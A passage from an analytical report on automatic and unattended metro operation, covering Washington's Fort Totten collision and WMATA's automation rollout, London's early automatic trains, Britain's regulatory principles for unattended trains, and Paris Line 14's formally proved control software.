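Washington's equipment calculated speed commands only from the current state of the blocks, without using trains' positions a moment earlier. A system like BART's SORS would have retained train 214's last detected position and kept train 112 where it was.

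### The warnings before the collision

The same kind of failure had nearly caused two collisions in 2005, in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn stations. A circuit there failed to detect a stopped train, and the automatic train behind it kept going until its operator saw the danger and stopped about 50 feet short. When that train moved into the faulty block, the circuit failed to detect it too, and the operator of the next train stopped about 20 feet behind it. Both operators made up for the failure of train protection, which the operator of train 112 had no time to do.

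WMATA's engineers learned from Rosslyn that a faulty circuit could detect a train at either end of a block and miss it in the middle, so they told technicians to test the middle as well. They also wrote software that searched past records for blocks that had cleared implausibly soon after a train reached the next one, and recommended running it every month.

None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about the instruction to test the middle of the block, and WMATA could find no records of the monthly searches. The crew that worked on the Fort Totten circuit and the technicians who checked it afterwards both believed it had passed. The NTSB found that a test in the middle of the block would have exposed the fault and could have prevented the accident.

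Controllers had little chance of catching it either, because their system produced about 8,000 track circuit alarms a week, classed them as minor, and cleared them automatically if nobody responded within a minute. A 1980 study of possible causes of collisions had not covered failures of the train control equipment.

The Rosslyn records also show how little the absence of accidents can prove. They go back to 1988, when the track circuit was already intermittently failing to detect trains. It continued to do so for 17 years without a collision.

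### What manual driving did and did not fix

A manually driven train in Washington still receives its speed limit from the track circuits, and the protection system brakes it if it goes too fast. If train 112 had been in manual mode, the same fault would have allowed its operator to drive at 55 miles per hour towards a train she could not see.

Manual driving may have made operators more attentive. The NTSB cited research showing that people who supervise a very reliable automatic system often fail to notice when it goes wrong. An operator who is controlling the speed might react sooner or approach a curve more cautiously, but this helps only if the operator can see the obstacle in time. The NTSB also observed that operators driving by hand often run below the permitted speed, and that slower trains are more likely to stop entirely within a faulty block, so manual driving may have made that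 part of the hazard worse.

Separate measures, unrelated to who drove the trains, addressed the fault itself. WMATA began running its search software twice a day. In late 2009 its technicians tested 1,482 track circuits and found pulses of the dangerous type in 82 of them, though in only eight circuits were the pulses strong enough for WMATA to require a correction. The NTSB considered the remaining risk unacceptable and recommended removing every circuit module of that generation. It also wanted a system that would detect a lost train in real time, because the search software could find a failure only after it had happened.

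Manual driving was a reasonable precaution while the cause was uncertain, but it is harder to justify for the 14 years after the NTSB published its findings. In Fortune's *The transit world is where innovation goes to die* (2026), WMATA's chief executive, Randy Clarke, said that the problem at Fort Totten had nothing to do with the automatic driving system, which he compared to cruise control, but acknowledged that the crash had "paralyzed" WMATA's plans for many years.

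### The return to automatic driving

By the time WMATA wanted to bring automatic driving back, it had a stronger regulator. The NTSB had criticised the previous oversight body as ineffective and having too little authority. That body's eventual successor, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), can fine WMATA and order it to suspend service or take equipment out of use.

WMATA had to complete a safety certification process, in which it identified the hazards of automatic driving and showed how it would control them. The commission watched tests and training, reviewed documents and held workshops with WMATA's staff. It then had to concur before passengers could ride automatically driven trains. According to the commission's annual report (WMSC, 2026), concurrence means that WMATA has followed its own certification plan and kept its written safety commitments. Concurrence is narrower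 than a finding that the system meets a numerical safety target.

WMATA gave notice on 1 November 2024 that it intended to use automatic driving on the Red Line. The commission concurred on 9 December and also allowed trains to return to the line's higher design speeds. Regular automatic service began on 15 December. Operators stayed in their cabs, and by April all 206 active Red Line operators had qualified to use the system.

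WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025) gives the reasons for the change. Trains ran from one end of the line to the other in 66 minutes instead of 70, and at more even intervals. WMATA expected to save about $7 million in a year once every line was running automatically at its design speed. It also expected fewer trains to pass red signals.

### What the first months showed

The first problem was station overruns. Trains must stop at a marker at the far end of the platform, where the front of an eight-car train should be. By late January 2025, the Red Line had recorded 133 overruns since the change, 119 of them in automatic mode, according to the WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025).

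Operators had caused some of these by intervening. WMATA identified the ATO Stop button, which applies the brakes, and the Cancel Station Stop button as likely causes. On 31 December it told operators not to press Cancel Station Stop, and to press ATO Stop only if the train lost its programmed stop or was still going too fast near the stopping point. In February a commission inspector made an unannounced visit to a training class and confirmed that the instructors were teaching the new rules.

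Overruns then became less common.

| Period | Automatic trains, Red Line | Manual trains, all lines |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December to 15 January | 84 | 24 |
| 16 January to 15 February | 69 | 24 |
| 16 February to 15 March | 46 | 25 |
| 16 March to 5 April | 13 | 17 |

The last period covers only three weeks, but its 13 overruns are equivalent to about 19 a month, a large improvement on 84. Automatic trains were still less accurate than manual ones. WMATA counted 674,249 automatic stops over the whole 112 days, and it reports 1.15 million stops a month across all lines, or about 4.2 million over the same period. On these figures, automatic trains overran about three times in every 10,000 stops, roughly 12 times as often as manual trains. In the last three weeks, they overran about four times as often as manual trains.

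WMATA emphasised that 99.97% of automatic stops had been at the marker. This figure seems to leave out trains that stopped too early, because the remaining 0.03% is about 200 stops, and the 212 overruns in the table already account for all of them. In January, an inspector spent an hour at Union Station and saw four of 21 trains stop short, according to the WMSC's *ATO Operation, Train Operations, and Station Berthing* (2025). Only one of the four operators contacted the control centre as the rules required, so a count based on operators' reports would have missed the other three errors.

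WMATA also reported that no train had passed a red signal on the Red Line since the change, while three had done so on the manually driven lines. This is weak evidence that automatic trains pass fewer red signals, because they made only about 16% of all stops. If both modes were equally likely to pass a red signal at any given stop, each incident would have had an 84% chance of involving a manual train, and the chance that all three did would be 0.84³, or 59%. Even if automatic trains had made a third of the stops, that chance would be 30%.

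By the 3/n rule, 674,249 stops without an incident show only that automatic trains pass red signals less than about once in 225,000 stops. Manual trains had passed one about every 1.2 million stops, so automatic trains could have been passing them five times as often and still have had no incidents in this period. The design gives good reason to expect automatic trains to do better, since automatic train operation follows the speed commands and does not get distracted. The first four months of service added very little evidence for that.

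### Whether an overrun is a safety matter

WMATA planned to start automatic service on the Green Line on 13 April 2025. On 3 April the commission refused to concur, mainly because WMATA could not tell whether the overruns were isolated or systemic. About 220 overruns had occurred on the Red Line by then, according to WTOP's *Even more automation could be coming to Metro* (2025).

WMATA argued that overruns were mostly a reliability problem and had no connection with the equipment that detects trains and keeps them apart. Federal rules did not require WMATA to report them, and two other transit agencies it surveyed did not count them as safety events. Track workers had protection, such as flaggers and lookouts, that did not depend on how a train was driven.

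The commission was concerned that a train overrunning the platform could hit a worker or a piece of equipment. Passengers might also be unable to escape onto the platform in an emergency, and police might be unable to board.

WMATA was right that an overrun leaves train protection intact, but its comparison with two other agencies was weak. One ran mostly eight-car trains at platforms long enough for ten, and the other ran six-car trains at platforms long enough for eight. Their trains can often overshoot the stopping point and still have every door beside the platform. Washington runs mostly eight-car trains at eight-car platforms, so there is no spare length. WMATA's argument about track workers also assumed that people followed the protection rules, which the commission had reason to check. In June it adopted an investigation report on improper protection of workers at Southern Avenue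 station the previous August.

WMATA also could not rely on its Green Line tests, which had covered just over 1,300 station stops. At the Red Line's average rate, that many stops would produce about 0.4 overruns, so the tests would probably have had none even if the Green Line was going to have the same problem.

### What changed before the approval

The delay gave WMATA time to understand the causes better. At Judiciary Square, the station with the most overruns, it found that its 7000-series cars were falsely detecting the coils between the rails that trains use to measure the distance to their stopping point. WMATA had adjusted the antennas on these cars in 2024 to prevent overruns, but in mid-April it discovered that something had compromised the adjustment. The Green Line had been scheduled to open at about that time.

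The WMSC's *Minutes* (2025) list what the commission asked for on 5 May. A WMATA committee with the power to order changes had to review every overrun. WMATA had to provide dates for correcting the antennas and for disabling the Cancel Station Stop button on every car. It also had to check that operators, controllers and track workers were following the rules, and to give track workers extra protection until it had corrected the 7000-series cars.

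The commission also rejected WMATA's goal of 99% stopping accuracy as a measure of safety, accepting it only as a baseline for performance. A railway that makes 1.15 million stops a month could meet that goal even if 11,500 of them were inaccurate.

WMATA replied on 13 May with the committee's terms, the schedules and its plans for checking compliance. It had also learned that key parts of the software change in the 7000-series cars were not at risk of being lost, so the commission dropped its demand for extra protection. The commission concurred for the Green and Yellow lines on 20 May, five weeks after WMATA had hoped to start.

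The commission approved the step while much of the repair work was still unfinished, because WMATA now had explanations for the overruns, dates for the remaining work and a way to investigate new cases. This would have been a poor basis for accepting a fault in train protection, but it was more reasonable for stopping errors, because an operator was still in the cab and any one error was likely to do little harm.

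By the commission's meeting on 10 June, the Green and Yellow lines had recorded 25 overruns, compared with 40 in the Red Line's first ten days. The commission thought the earlier lessons had helped, but overruns rose again after the remaining lines switched to automatic driving later in June. WMATA now downloads the data from each train that overruns to find out whether the car, the track equipment or the operator caused the overrun, and the commission continues to monitor the results.

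### The plan to remove the operators

WMATA now wants to run the Red Line at GoA4, which requires no staff aboard. Its board endorsed the project in April 2026. WMATA's *Endorsement of the Rail Modernization Program Vision and Red Line Modernization Project* (2026) proposes CBTC for all 32 miles of the line, along with converted cars and platform doors. WMATA chose to start with the Red Line because it is the oldest and busiest line and shares no track with the others in normal service.

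The new signalling would change how the metro detects trains, which is what failed in 2009. According to WMATA's *Rail Modernization Program* (2026), the metro still detects trains with more than 3,500 track circuits of 1970s and 1980s design. The programme has three steps: new signalling and cars, then protection at the platforms, then a new way of operating. WMATA says each step is worth taking by itself, so it could stop after the second and keep its operators.

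To support installing platform doors, WMATA's *Rail Modernization Update* (2026) cites six deaths in 2024, eight in 2025 and ten in 2026 by July, as well as 123 trespassing incidents in each of the two full years. Those 24 deaths are far more than the nine in the 2009 collision, but WMATA does not estimate how many of these deaths the doors would have prevented. Doors would prevent the same deaths with or without an operator on the train, so their benefit is not an argument for removing the operator.

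WMATA prefers platform doors about five and a half feet high. Doors that reach the ceiling would separate the platform from the track completely, but they would need a new ventilation system. WMATA considers them infeasible in its existing stations.

The cost is uncertain. In April 2025, WTOP reported an estimate of roughly $5.6 billion for full-scale automation, made up of about $3.6 billion for signals and cars and $2.1 billion for platform doors. The 2026 budget provides $913 million over six years for the Red Line. WMATA also hopes for a federal grant, and has said that without additional funding it cannot afford to both maintain and modernise the system. It estimates that full automation could eventually save $57 million a year. At that rate it would take almost a century to recover $5.6 billion, so the case for automation depends on other benefits, such as greater capacity, and on how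 much of the equipment WMATA would have to replace anyway.

A panel from the metros of Copenhagen, London and Madrid and the Honolulu transit authority reviewed the plan in spring 2026 through the American Public Transportation Association, an industry body. The panel agreed with starting on the Red Line and aiming for GoA4. It advised WMATA to estimate the cost of doors at all 27 stations, check whether its cars and other existing systems were reliable enough to run without staff, and plan for disruption during construction. The panel's advice is useful because its members have managed similar projects, but they assessed the planning and could not show that the finished line would be safe. WMATA expects to hire an independent safety assessor in summer 2027.

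Amalgamated Transit Union Local 689, which represents about 8,500 WMATA employees, considers the plan premature. Its spokesman, Benjamin Lynn, told Ryan (2026, *Metro board to vote on plan to fully automate Red Line*) that WMATA should first deal with roughly $15 billion of repairs it has already identified. The union worries about jobs and about passengers' safety on a train with no operator.

WMATA's public reply has been general, saying that modernisation would make the railway "even safer and more efficient", in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Metro board votes to automate Red Line fully with driverless trains*. WMATA addresses the point about repairs more directly in its board paper. Signal failures already cause delays and replacement parts are hard to find, so new signalling would itself be a repair. That is a good argument for the first step of the programme, but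 it does not explain why WMATA should remove the operators.

Washington's history supports the union on maintenance, since the 2009 collision at Fort Totten followed a botched check of a repaired circuit. The evidence on the value of operators is mixed. Two operators prevented collisions at Rosslyn in 2005, but a third could not prevent the one at Fort Totten. An unattended line would have nobody in the cab to intervene, so its train protection would have to catch such failures without help. WMATA must also decide who would reach passengers on a stalled train, and how quickly. Its description of how the future line would operate is due in November 2027.

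## Britain: automatic driving, attendants, and conditions for unattended trains

London opened the Victoria line in September 1968, four years before BART opened, with automatically driven trains and an operator in each cab. In 1987 the Docklands Light Railway began running trains with an attendant aboard but no driver at the front. In 2024 the Office of Rail and Road set out what it expects of passenger trains with no staff aboard. Glasgow plans to run its Subway this way.

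### The trials before the Victoria line

London Transport started with laboratory tests in 1962 and then equipped a single train. From 8 April 1963, that train carried passengers under automatic control on the District line between Stamford Brook and Ravenscourt Park. The Chief Inspecting Officer of Railways, the government's senior railway safety inspector, had already examined and tested the equipment. According to Hansard (1963), the parliamentary record, he was satisfied that the trial did not endanger the public. The transport minister approved the trial on the basis that the motorman stayed in the driving compartment.

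A year later, on 5 April 1964, London Transport switched the whole service between Hainault and Woodford, a five-station shuttle in the north-east suburbs, to automatic driving. The line was small and largely self-contained, but it had junctions, crossovers and speed restrictions like those elsewhere on the Underground. Four automatic trains ran the service, and some manually driven trains still used the track to reach the depot.

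The engineers kept driving and protection separate. London Transport's chief signal and mechanical engineers, R. Dell and A. W. Manser, describe the system in Railway Signaling & Communications' *Automatic Train Operation* (1965). To stop a train at a station, they fed audio-frequency currents into ten-foot lengths of rail on the approach. The frequency gave the target speed, with 3,000 cycles per second meaning 30 miles per hour. The train compared this speed with its own, then braked harder if it was going too fast and more gently if too slowly.

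A train received these commands only at certain points, so Dell and Manser did not consider them fully fail-safe. They protected the train with a separate, continuous current in the rails, which trackside equipment interrupted at a set rate. At 420 pulses a minute, the train could run at full speed. At 270 or 180, it had to stay below 25 miles per hour. If it received no code, it made an emergency stop.

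The most dangerous fault would have turned a slow code into a faster one. The engineers therefore generated the slower codes with a pendulum, whose weight contained the magnets that kept it swinging. A cracked spring would slow the pendulum and produce a more restrictive code, and if the weight fell off, the code would stop. An electronic circuit generated the 420 code, and it could do little harm by running fast because that code already allowed full speed.

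### What the trials found

Dell and Manser list no failures. Smith (1966), in *Victoria Line Signalling Principles*, mentions only "minor alterations" after the Hainault service began. The best-documented weakness is stopping accuracy. In tests at Chigwell, trains approaching at three different speeds stopped one, eight and eight feet from the calculated point. London Transport had set limits of seven and a half feet either way. After further tests with more closely spaced commands at low speed, it aimed for five feet on the Victoria line. The engineers had favoured hard braking over precision because a train that slows early to stop exactly delays the one behind.

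By 13 June 1964, the automatic trains had covered 94,052 car-miles, or about 23,500 miles for a four-car train. Even if there were no dangerous failures in that distance, the 3/n rule would show only that they occurred less than once in about 7,800 train-miles. Four years at the same pace without a dangerous failure would raise that figure to about 160,000 train-miles. In February 1968, an MP called for experiments with computer-driven trains. A junior transport minister replied that London had been running automatic trains at Hainault for four years, but he cited none of the trial's results (Hansard, 1968).

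The trial was good evidence that the trains could provide a regular service. The case for their safety depended more on the protection layer, which could stop a train whatever the driving equipment did. Some of the trial evidence came from hardware that the Victoria line did not use, because London Transport replaced the relays aboard the trains with solid-state circuits for that line. At the meeting where Smith presented his paper, a colleague asked how these circuits met the fail-safe requirement. Smith, who worked on the signalling, admitted that he did not know much about them. The colleague had also warned that engineers had to judge the safety of the whole system, not just their own department's part of it.

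Smith was firmer when someone asked whether the track equipment should switch to another code if a code generator failed. He preferred to let the code disappear and the trains stop, because a substitute could leave "failed equipment which no-one knew about". The faulty circuits at Rosslyn and Fort Totten in Washington later showed how long a hidden fault can last when trains keep running.

### What the driver still did

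Ten days after the Hainault service began, the transport minister, Ernest Marples, told Parliament that the trains were not driverless. According to Hansard (1964), the operator at the front kept a lookout, worked the doors and took over the controls if necessary. Tube trains then normally had a guard to work the doors, so automatic driving removed the guard's job before the driver's.

The operator also started the train from each station by pressing two buttons, which guarded against an accidental start. The buttons worked only if the train was stationary, its passenger doors were closed and it was receiving the full-speed code. The equipment checked the doors and the track ahead, while the operator judged whether the platform was safe. After stopping at a red signal between stations, the train restarted by itself when the signal cleared. At Woodford, the operator drove the train by hand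 into a siding and back to the other platform.

If automatic driving failed on the Victoria line, the operator could drive at up to 22 miles per hour while the train still received a code, and at up to 10 without one. The emergency brake enforced both limits. A manually driven train also had to wait further back when a station was occupied, whereas an automatic train could follow the departing train in at low speed. With trains driven manually, the line could not have kept to its designed headway of 82 seconds, but drivers would never have had to run at full speed without protection. Engineers have since re-signalled the line, and according to Rail Engineer, the driver can now run at full line speed under protection if automatic driving fails.

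### Why Docklands kept its attendants

The Docklands Light Railway's accident on 10 March 1987, before the line opened, is poor evidence against automatic driving because someone was driving the train manually. The train ran through the buffers at Island Gardens, then an elevated terminus, and was left hanging over the end of the track. The test was unauthorised, and engineers had not yet installed modifications intended to prevent such an accident. The weakness was in the manual mode and the control of testing. A speed limit enforced by the train, like the Victoria line's 10 miles per hour, is meant for this kind of situation.

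The railway opened later that year with an attendant on every train. The trains could technically run unattended, but the attendant still had work to do. The stations have no platform doors, so the attendant checks the platform edge before closing the train doors. The attendant can also drive the train if the automatic system fails, and is already with the passengers if they have to leave the train between stations, often on a viaduct.

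These jobs are the most likely reason the attendants have stayed. Removing the attendants would require other ways to protect the platform edge, move a failed train and get people off it. ASLEF, Britain's largest train drivers' union, also argued in its reply to the regulator that unattended running is more complicated on exposed railways such as Docklands than in tunnels, and that converting an existing network would be expensive. The reply is published in the Office of Rail and Road's *Responses to ORR's January 2022 consultation on draft Goal Setting Principles*.

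When the Office of Rail and Road opened that consultation, Britain's unattended passenger trains were mainly the shuttles at Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted airports.

### What the regulator expects of unattended trains

The Office of Rail and Road published its final principles on 8 July 2024. They set goals and let railways decide how to meet them. Six of the principles show how much work the regulator expects a railway to reassign when no staff are aboard.

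| Requirement | Driver's task that it replaces |
|---|---|
| An outcome at least as good as with human drivers and signallers | The whole job, including noticing damaged track and bad weather |
| Positive confirmation before any movement | Checking that the train, doors and platform edge are safe before starting |
| A recorded cause before restarting after certain alarms | Finding out why the train stopped and deciding whether to continue |
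| A proving run after more than 24 hours without unattended service | Watching the line for damage and obstacles from the first train |
| No unattended running with a person known to be on the track | Keeping a lookout and slowing down or stopping for people |
| An evacuation plan with timings | Keeping passengers calm and leading them to safety |

Positive confirmation requires the system to establish, before a train leaves a platform, that every door is closed and clear and that it has detected nothing in the gap beside the train or on the track ahead. The absence of an alarm is not enough. Detection at the platform edge must continue until the whole train has left. A train that has stopped between stations also needs confirmation from its own equipment before it restarts, even if the signalling permits it to move. The Hainault trains could restart on the signal alone because an operator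 was watching the track.

If an obstacle detector or a forced door stops a train, an authorised and competent person must record the suspected cause, how it was resolved, and that it is safe to continue. This makes it harder for a busy controller to dismiss alarms out of habit. But the recorded cause can be wrong. RSSB, Britain's rail safety and standards body, pointed out in its consultation response that a quick visual inspection does not always reveal the cause of a door fault, especially if the train doors and platform doors are interlocked.

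The rule about people on the track also applies when there is good reason to suspect that someone is there. It can work only if somebody finds out that a person may be on the track, so the principles call for alarms on the authorised entrances to the line. The alarms would not detect a passenger who climbs down from a platform, which is one reason to have platform barriers or obstacle detectors as well.

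Obstacle detection may be the hardest of the driver's tasks to replace. RSSB's reviewers knew of onboard systems that braked only after the train had hit something, and of trackside detectors that often raised false alarms, for instance because of a pigeon. They suggested limiting one of the requirements to what was reasonably practicable. The final principles apply that limit to obstacle detection, which must also cover a greater distance as the train's speed increases. A railway therefore has to show why better detection would be impracticable, but its system may not have to detect everything an attentive driver would see. The railway would still have to achieve an equally safe outcome, perhaps by keeping obstacles off the track.

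Drivers also adjust to slippery rails. Railway Signaling & Communications describes a switch for this on the automatic pilot that Stockholm was testing in the 1960s. It let the operator make the train brake more gently on the one or two days a year when a particular kind of snow fell. Under the British principles, an unattended system must detect slippery conditions itself and alert the controllers, and the operator must have a plan for running trains in them.

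### How the proving run and evacuation rules changed

The Office of Rail and Road's draft of January 2022 would have required a railway to confirm that the line was safe before each day's unattended service. It suggested doing this by running an empty train over the whole line, unless service continued around the clock. The final version requires a proving run, but only after unattended running has stopped for more than 24 hours, so an ordinary overnight closure does not trigger it. An empty train must still run over any section closed for repairs or maintenance before it reopens. The railway must also be satisfied at all times that its track is safe.

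The proving train may itself run unattended, but only slowly enough for its detectors to stop it short of an obstacle. This limits the risk from an undiscovered obstruction, but it relies on the same detectors that will protect the passenger trains. A person on board might notice problems the detectors were not designed to find, such as a damaged cable or a leaking wall. The principles allow a railway to put someone on the proving train but do not require it.

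The evacuation rule became stricter. The draft called for timings that would keep passengers from waiting too long on a stationary train. The final version also requires the plan to keep control and get people out promptly at least as effectively as staff aboard would. This is demanding because an attendant can speak to passengers immediately, while a rescuer may have to walk through a tunnel after someone has made the track safe. Controllers must therefore be able to talk to every carriage for as long as the worst foreseeable incident might last. If passengers force a door, the train must stop, alert the controllers and cut off the electricity.

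The final principles allow three ways to recover a failed train after evacuating it. Someone can drive it from a console aboard, a controller can drive it remotely with a view of the track, or another train can move it. RSSB noted that staff aboard would rarely have to drive by sight, so the railway's rules would have to set out how they maintain their competence and route knowledge.

### The drivers' union and the regulator

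ASLEF, which then had more than 21,000 members, did not oppose having principles for unattended trains. It thought the draft covered the main safety points, but it wanted several changes and was still concerned about emergencies without staff aboard. It also worried that controllers might have to assess incidents, respond to them and drive trains remotely.

The Office of Rail and Road published the consultation responses on the same day as the final principles (*Draft principles for the operation of unattended passenger trains*, 2022). Its clearest reply to the union is in the changes it made to the text, although other people's comments may also have influenced them.

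ASLEF had noticed that the draft did not say what should happen if a train never received confirmation that it was safe to move. In the final version, the railway sets a time limit, after which it must treat the train as failed and start the recovery process. The union also wanted obstacle and derailment detection to work on the way into and out of depots, where it had lost members in accidents, and the final text covers this. It also adds protection against cyber-attacks and unauthorised access to the control equipment, but it leaves out ASLEF's suggestion that the train should have to check that its driving panel is locked before moving.

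The union did not get its main request, that someone physically inspect the train or platform after an obstacle alarm. It argued that faults, blind spots and obstructions could make camera images unreliable. The final principles require a competent person to authorise the restart but do not specify where that person must be. On unauthorised door openings, the regulator moved further from the union's position. The draft required someone to intervene aboard the train, but the final version requires only authorisation and a written record.

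ASLEF's argument is strongest when a person may be under or beside the train, because restarting could kill someone the cameras cannot see. But if staff had to attend every alarm, false alarms could leave passengers stuck in tunnels and tempted to climb out. Under the principles, each railway decides which alarms a controller can resolve remotely. To make that decision, it needs evidence of what its cameras can show and how quickly staff can reach a train, including at the worst point on the line.

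### Glasgow's Subway

Glasgow has easier conditions for unattended running than Docklands. Its Subway is a closed loop, almost entirely underground, and shares no track with other railways. Strathclyde Partnership for Transport, the public body that runs it, has undertaken a programme of new trains, automated signalling, a new control centre and platform-edge barriers. The Office of Rail and Road uses these features to illustrate how ideas about controlling risk have developed since Docklands opened.

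The first new trains entered passenger service in December 2023, with drivers. In July 2024 the regulator still described the ability to run unattended as an aim of the programme. Before the railway can take the drivers off, it needs working signalling, platform protection and a way to reach stranded passengers, as well as the new trains.

Glasgow also has to make the change on a line that people already use. In its consultation response, Transport for London asked whether the draft dealt adequately with converting an existing railway, including temporary boundaries between automatic and other operation. The final principles require a railway to manage such boundaries safely through its equipment, rules and infrastructure. They do not set a minimum period of trial running or number of trouble-free journeys before the last member of staff can leave the train, so Glasgow's operator will have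 to justify when to take that step in its own risk assessment.

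## Paris and Nuremberg: software proof, platform doors and mixed traffic

Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in October 1998 with no staff aboard its trains. Lille had run an unattended metro since 1983, but Line 14 was the first major use of a method for proving mathematically that train-control software meets its specification. RATP, the company that runs the Paris metro, later converted Lines 1 and 4 while passengers were still using them, so driven and unattended trains shared the track for over a year on each line. Nuremberg began running both kinds together in 2008. Because an unattended train has no driver to notice a person on the track, Paris put doors along its platforms and Nuremberg installed sensors that stop the train.

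### Proving the software for Line 14

Engineers using the B method, which dates from the late 1980s, start with a mathematical description of what a program must do, whereas programmers usually write the program first and then test it. The description includes invariants, which are conditions that must always stay true. The engineers then rewrite the description in steps, adding detail until they can translate it into code. At each step, called a refinement, they prove that the new version keeps the invariants and does nothing the previous version ruled out.

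Consider two trains heading the same way on one track, with distances in metres from the start of the line. The rear of the leading train is at *a*. The front of the following train would come to rest at *b* if it braked now. The system lets the following train go no further than a limit, *L*. The safety requirement is this invariant:

*b* ≤ *L* ≤ *a*

As long as the invariant holds, a train can always stop before it hits the one ahead. The engineers have to prove that the invariant holds at the start and that no operation can make it false.

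| Operation | When the program allows it | Why the invariant still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The leading train moves forward | Always | *a* increases, while *b* and *L* stay the same |
| The following train's stopping point advances by *n* metres | Only if *b* + *n* ≤ *L* | The new stopping point is still within the limit |
| The limit moves forward to *L′* | Only if *L* ≤ *L′* ≤ *a* | The new limit is beyond *b* but not beyond *a* |

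For each row, the engineers must prove a statement, called a proof obligation. The three proofs are short, but they cover every position on the line and every sequence of movements.

The third operation uses the leading train's true position, but the program has only a reported position, *r*, which may be wrong by up to *e* metres. A refinement could therefore move the limit to *r* − *e*, or leave it unchanged if *r* − *e* is behind the old limit. The engineers have to prove that the new limit is never beyond *a*. The invariant guarantees that the old limit was not beyond *a*, and *r* − *e* cannot be beyond *a* because the reported position is at most *e* metres too far forward.

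Suppose a programmer types *r* + *e* instead of *r* − *e*. The leading train's rear is at 495 metres, the train reports 500, and the margin is 10. The correct program sets the limit at 490 metres, but the faulty one sets it at 510, 15 metres past the rear of the leading train. Tests might miss the error if the trains in them never came close together. The engineers would find it when they tried to complete the proof, because nothing in the description implies that *r* + *e* is at most *a*.

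The software for Line 14 took over 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada code, according to *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020). Later systems are larger. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) describes a train controller whose critical parts needed about 500,000 lines of B and generated 160,000 proof obligations. Computers prove most obligations, but the rest take people a lot of work. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* gives an example with 23,000 obligations, where software proved 83% automatically and left about 3,900 for people.

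The same paper reports that nobody found a bug in Line 14's proved software after the proof was complete, either in three stages of testing or in over 20 years of service. The clean tests are stronger evidence than the years in service, because testing normally uncovers mistakes in a program of this size. Even if Line 14 had run as many hours as the 50-train metro imagined earlier, a clean record over 21 years would show only that dangerous failures occurred less often than about once in 2 million hours, far short of what SIL 4 requires.

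### What the proof left open

The invariant in the example does not include people, so a program that satisfied it would keep the two trains apart but could still drive one into a passenger who had fallen from the platform. Someone still has to check that the written requirements cover every hazard.

The proof also covers only part of the computer system. According to RATP slides published by Atelier B (2001), the method applies only to code that runs in sequence without interruption, and it doesn't cover timing or the basic software that the program runs on. A proved program could therefore calculate the right limit too late, or a faulty processor could corrupt a correct answer. Engineers need other protection against these failures, such as a second unit that checks the first.

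A proof can also rest on wrong assumptions about the railway. The first row of the table relies on the leading train never rolling backwards. The margin *e* relies on wheel slip never causing an error of more than *e* in a train's calculated position. The stopping point *b* depends on how well the train brakes. Engineers could have proved that a program using BART's original braking figure was correct, and its trains would still have stopped too late on wet rails.

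Some of the assumptions concern the layout of the track. Siemens used B to prove the control software for the San Juan metro, but the proof assumed certain facts about the network. Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues explain in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* that Siemens had to check these facts separately, and that the tool Atelier B ran out of memory on about 80 of them. They successfully used another tool, ProB, for this kind of check. The proof could not establish that the assumptions were true, but it required engineers to write them down precisely enough to be checked.

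### At least as safe as the existing railway

Line 14 also gave RATP an unattended metro to compare later ones with, and such comparisons matter under French law. A decree of May 2003, which applied when RATP converted Line 1, required a new or modified system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one or as existing systems providing comparable services. French engineers call this rule GAME, short for the French for "globally at least equivalent".

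The current version is in the Premier ministre's *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* (2017), the French decree on the safety of metros, trams and similar systems. It adds that the comparison must allow for improvements in good practice and for experience with the comparable system, so a railway cannot defend a known weakness by pointing to an older line that shares it.

The requirement that safety be equivalent "overall" still limits which risks a railway may trade against each other. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » (Globalement Au Moins Équivalent)* (2011), a guide from the state's technical service for cableways and guided transport, separates collective accidents, such as collisions and fires, from individual ones, such as a train hitting a pedestrian. A railway may not use a gain in individual safety to offset a greater collective risk. Platform doors on Line 1 therefore could not have justified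 a higher risk of collision, however many falls they prevented. A railway also may not count the lives it would save by attracting people from the roads.

The guide also allows a metro to be compared only with another metro that is already running under similar conditions and has a high standard of safety. The railway must then list every difference between the two and provide evidence about both. Equipment that is safe on one line may not be safe on another, because it has to work with different tracks, trains and stations.

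STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a later version, describes three ways for a railway to demonstrate safety: following recognised good practice, comparing its system with an existing one, or analysing the risks directly. A railway may combine them. Both versions reject a purely numerical demonstration for a whole railway because too many factors are involved, but accept that one may work well for a single function.

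The prefect, the state's local representative, controls each stage of a project through a series of safety files.

| Stage | What the transport authority submits | Prefect's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Early planning | The main features, hazards and safety aims | Gives an opinion |
| Before construction | A risk analysis, the design, a test programme and an independent assessment | Approves or refuses |
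| Before passenger service | Test results, operating rules, an emergency plan and another assessment | Authorises or refuses |
| Within a year of opening, if the prefect requires it | A final file, with an assessment | Gives an opinion |

According to *Rapport d'activité 2022* (Bachelard and Goudeau, 2023), the first file applies only to new lines, extensions and automation projects. If the prefect does not answer within three months of receiving a complete file submitted before construction or passenger service, the law treats this as a refusal. A railway therefore cannot enter service without approval just because the state is slow to reply.

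The independent assessor must not have helped to design, build or operate the system in the previous five years. The assessor's work is important because the state has few staff of its own. Bachelard and Goudeau's office, which examines the files for Paris, had 11 posts in 2022 and oversaw 106 systems, including metros, tourist railways and ski lifts, across north-western France and two overseas departments.

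The current decree bans test runs with passengers, and even an empty test train needs separate permission to run on a line in service. London and BART gathered evidence while carrying passengers, but a French railway has to complete its case for safety before it carries any. If an operator later wants to modify its automation without a new authorisation, STRMTG (2025) expects it to list every technical difference and show that safety has not declined.

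### Preparing Line 1 at night

Line 1 was much harder to automate than Line 14. It opened in 1900, has sharply curved platforms at Bastille, and was carrying 750,000 passengers a day when RATP converted it. Churchill, who directed the project, explains in *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* (2012) why RATP chose the line. Most of its equipment was due for replacement anyway, and its fairly new trains could move to Line 4. People on the track or in the tunnels and passengers blocking the doors also caused 72% of its delays, so platform doors could make the service more reliable as well as safer.

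RATP built the new system in stages. The dates below come from Churchill, Rail Engineer, UITP (the international public transport association, 2010) and RATP's *Metro line 1*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early 2006 | RATP tries three kinds of platform door at two stations on Line 13 |
| Autumn 2007 | Work on Line 1 begins, mostly at night |
| March 2009 | The first Line 1 station in use receives its doors |
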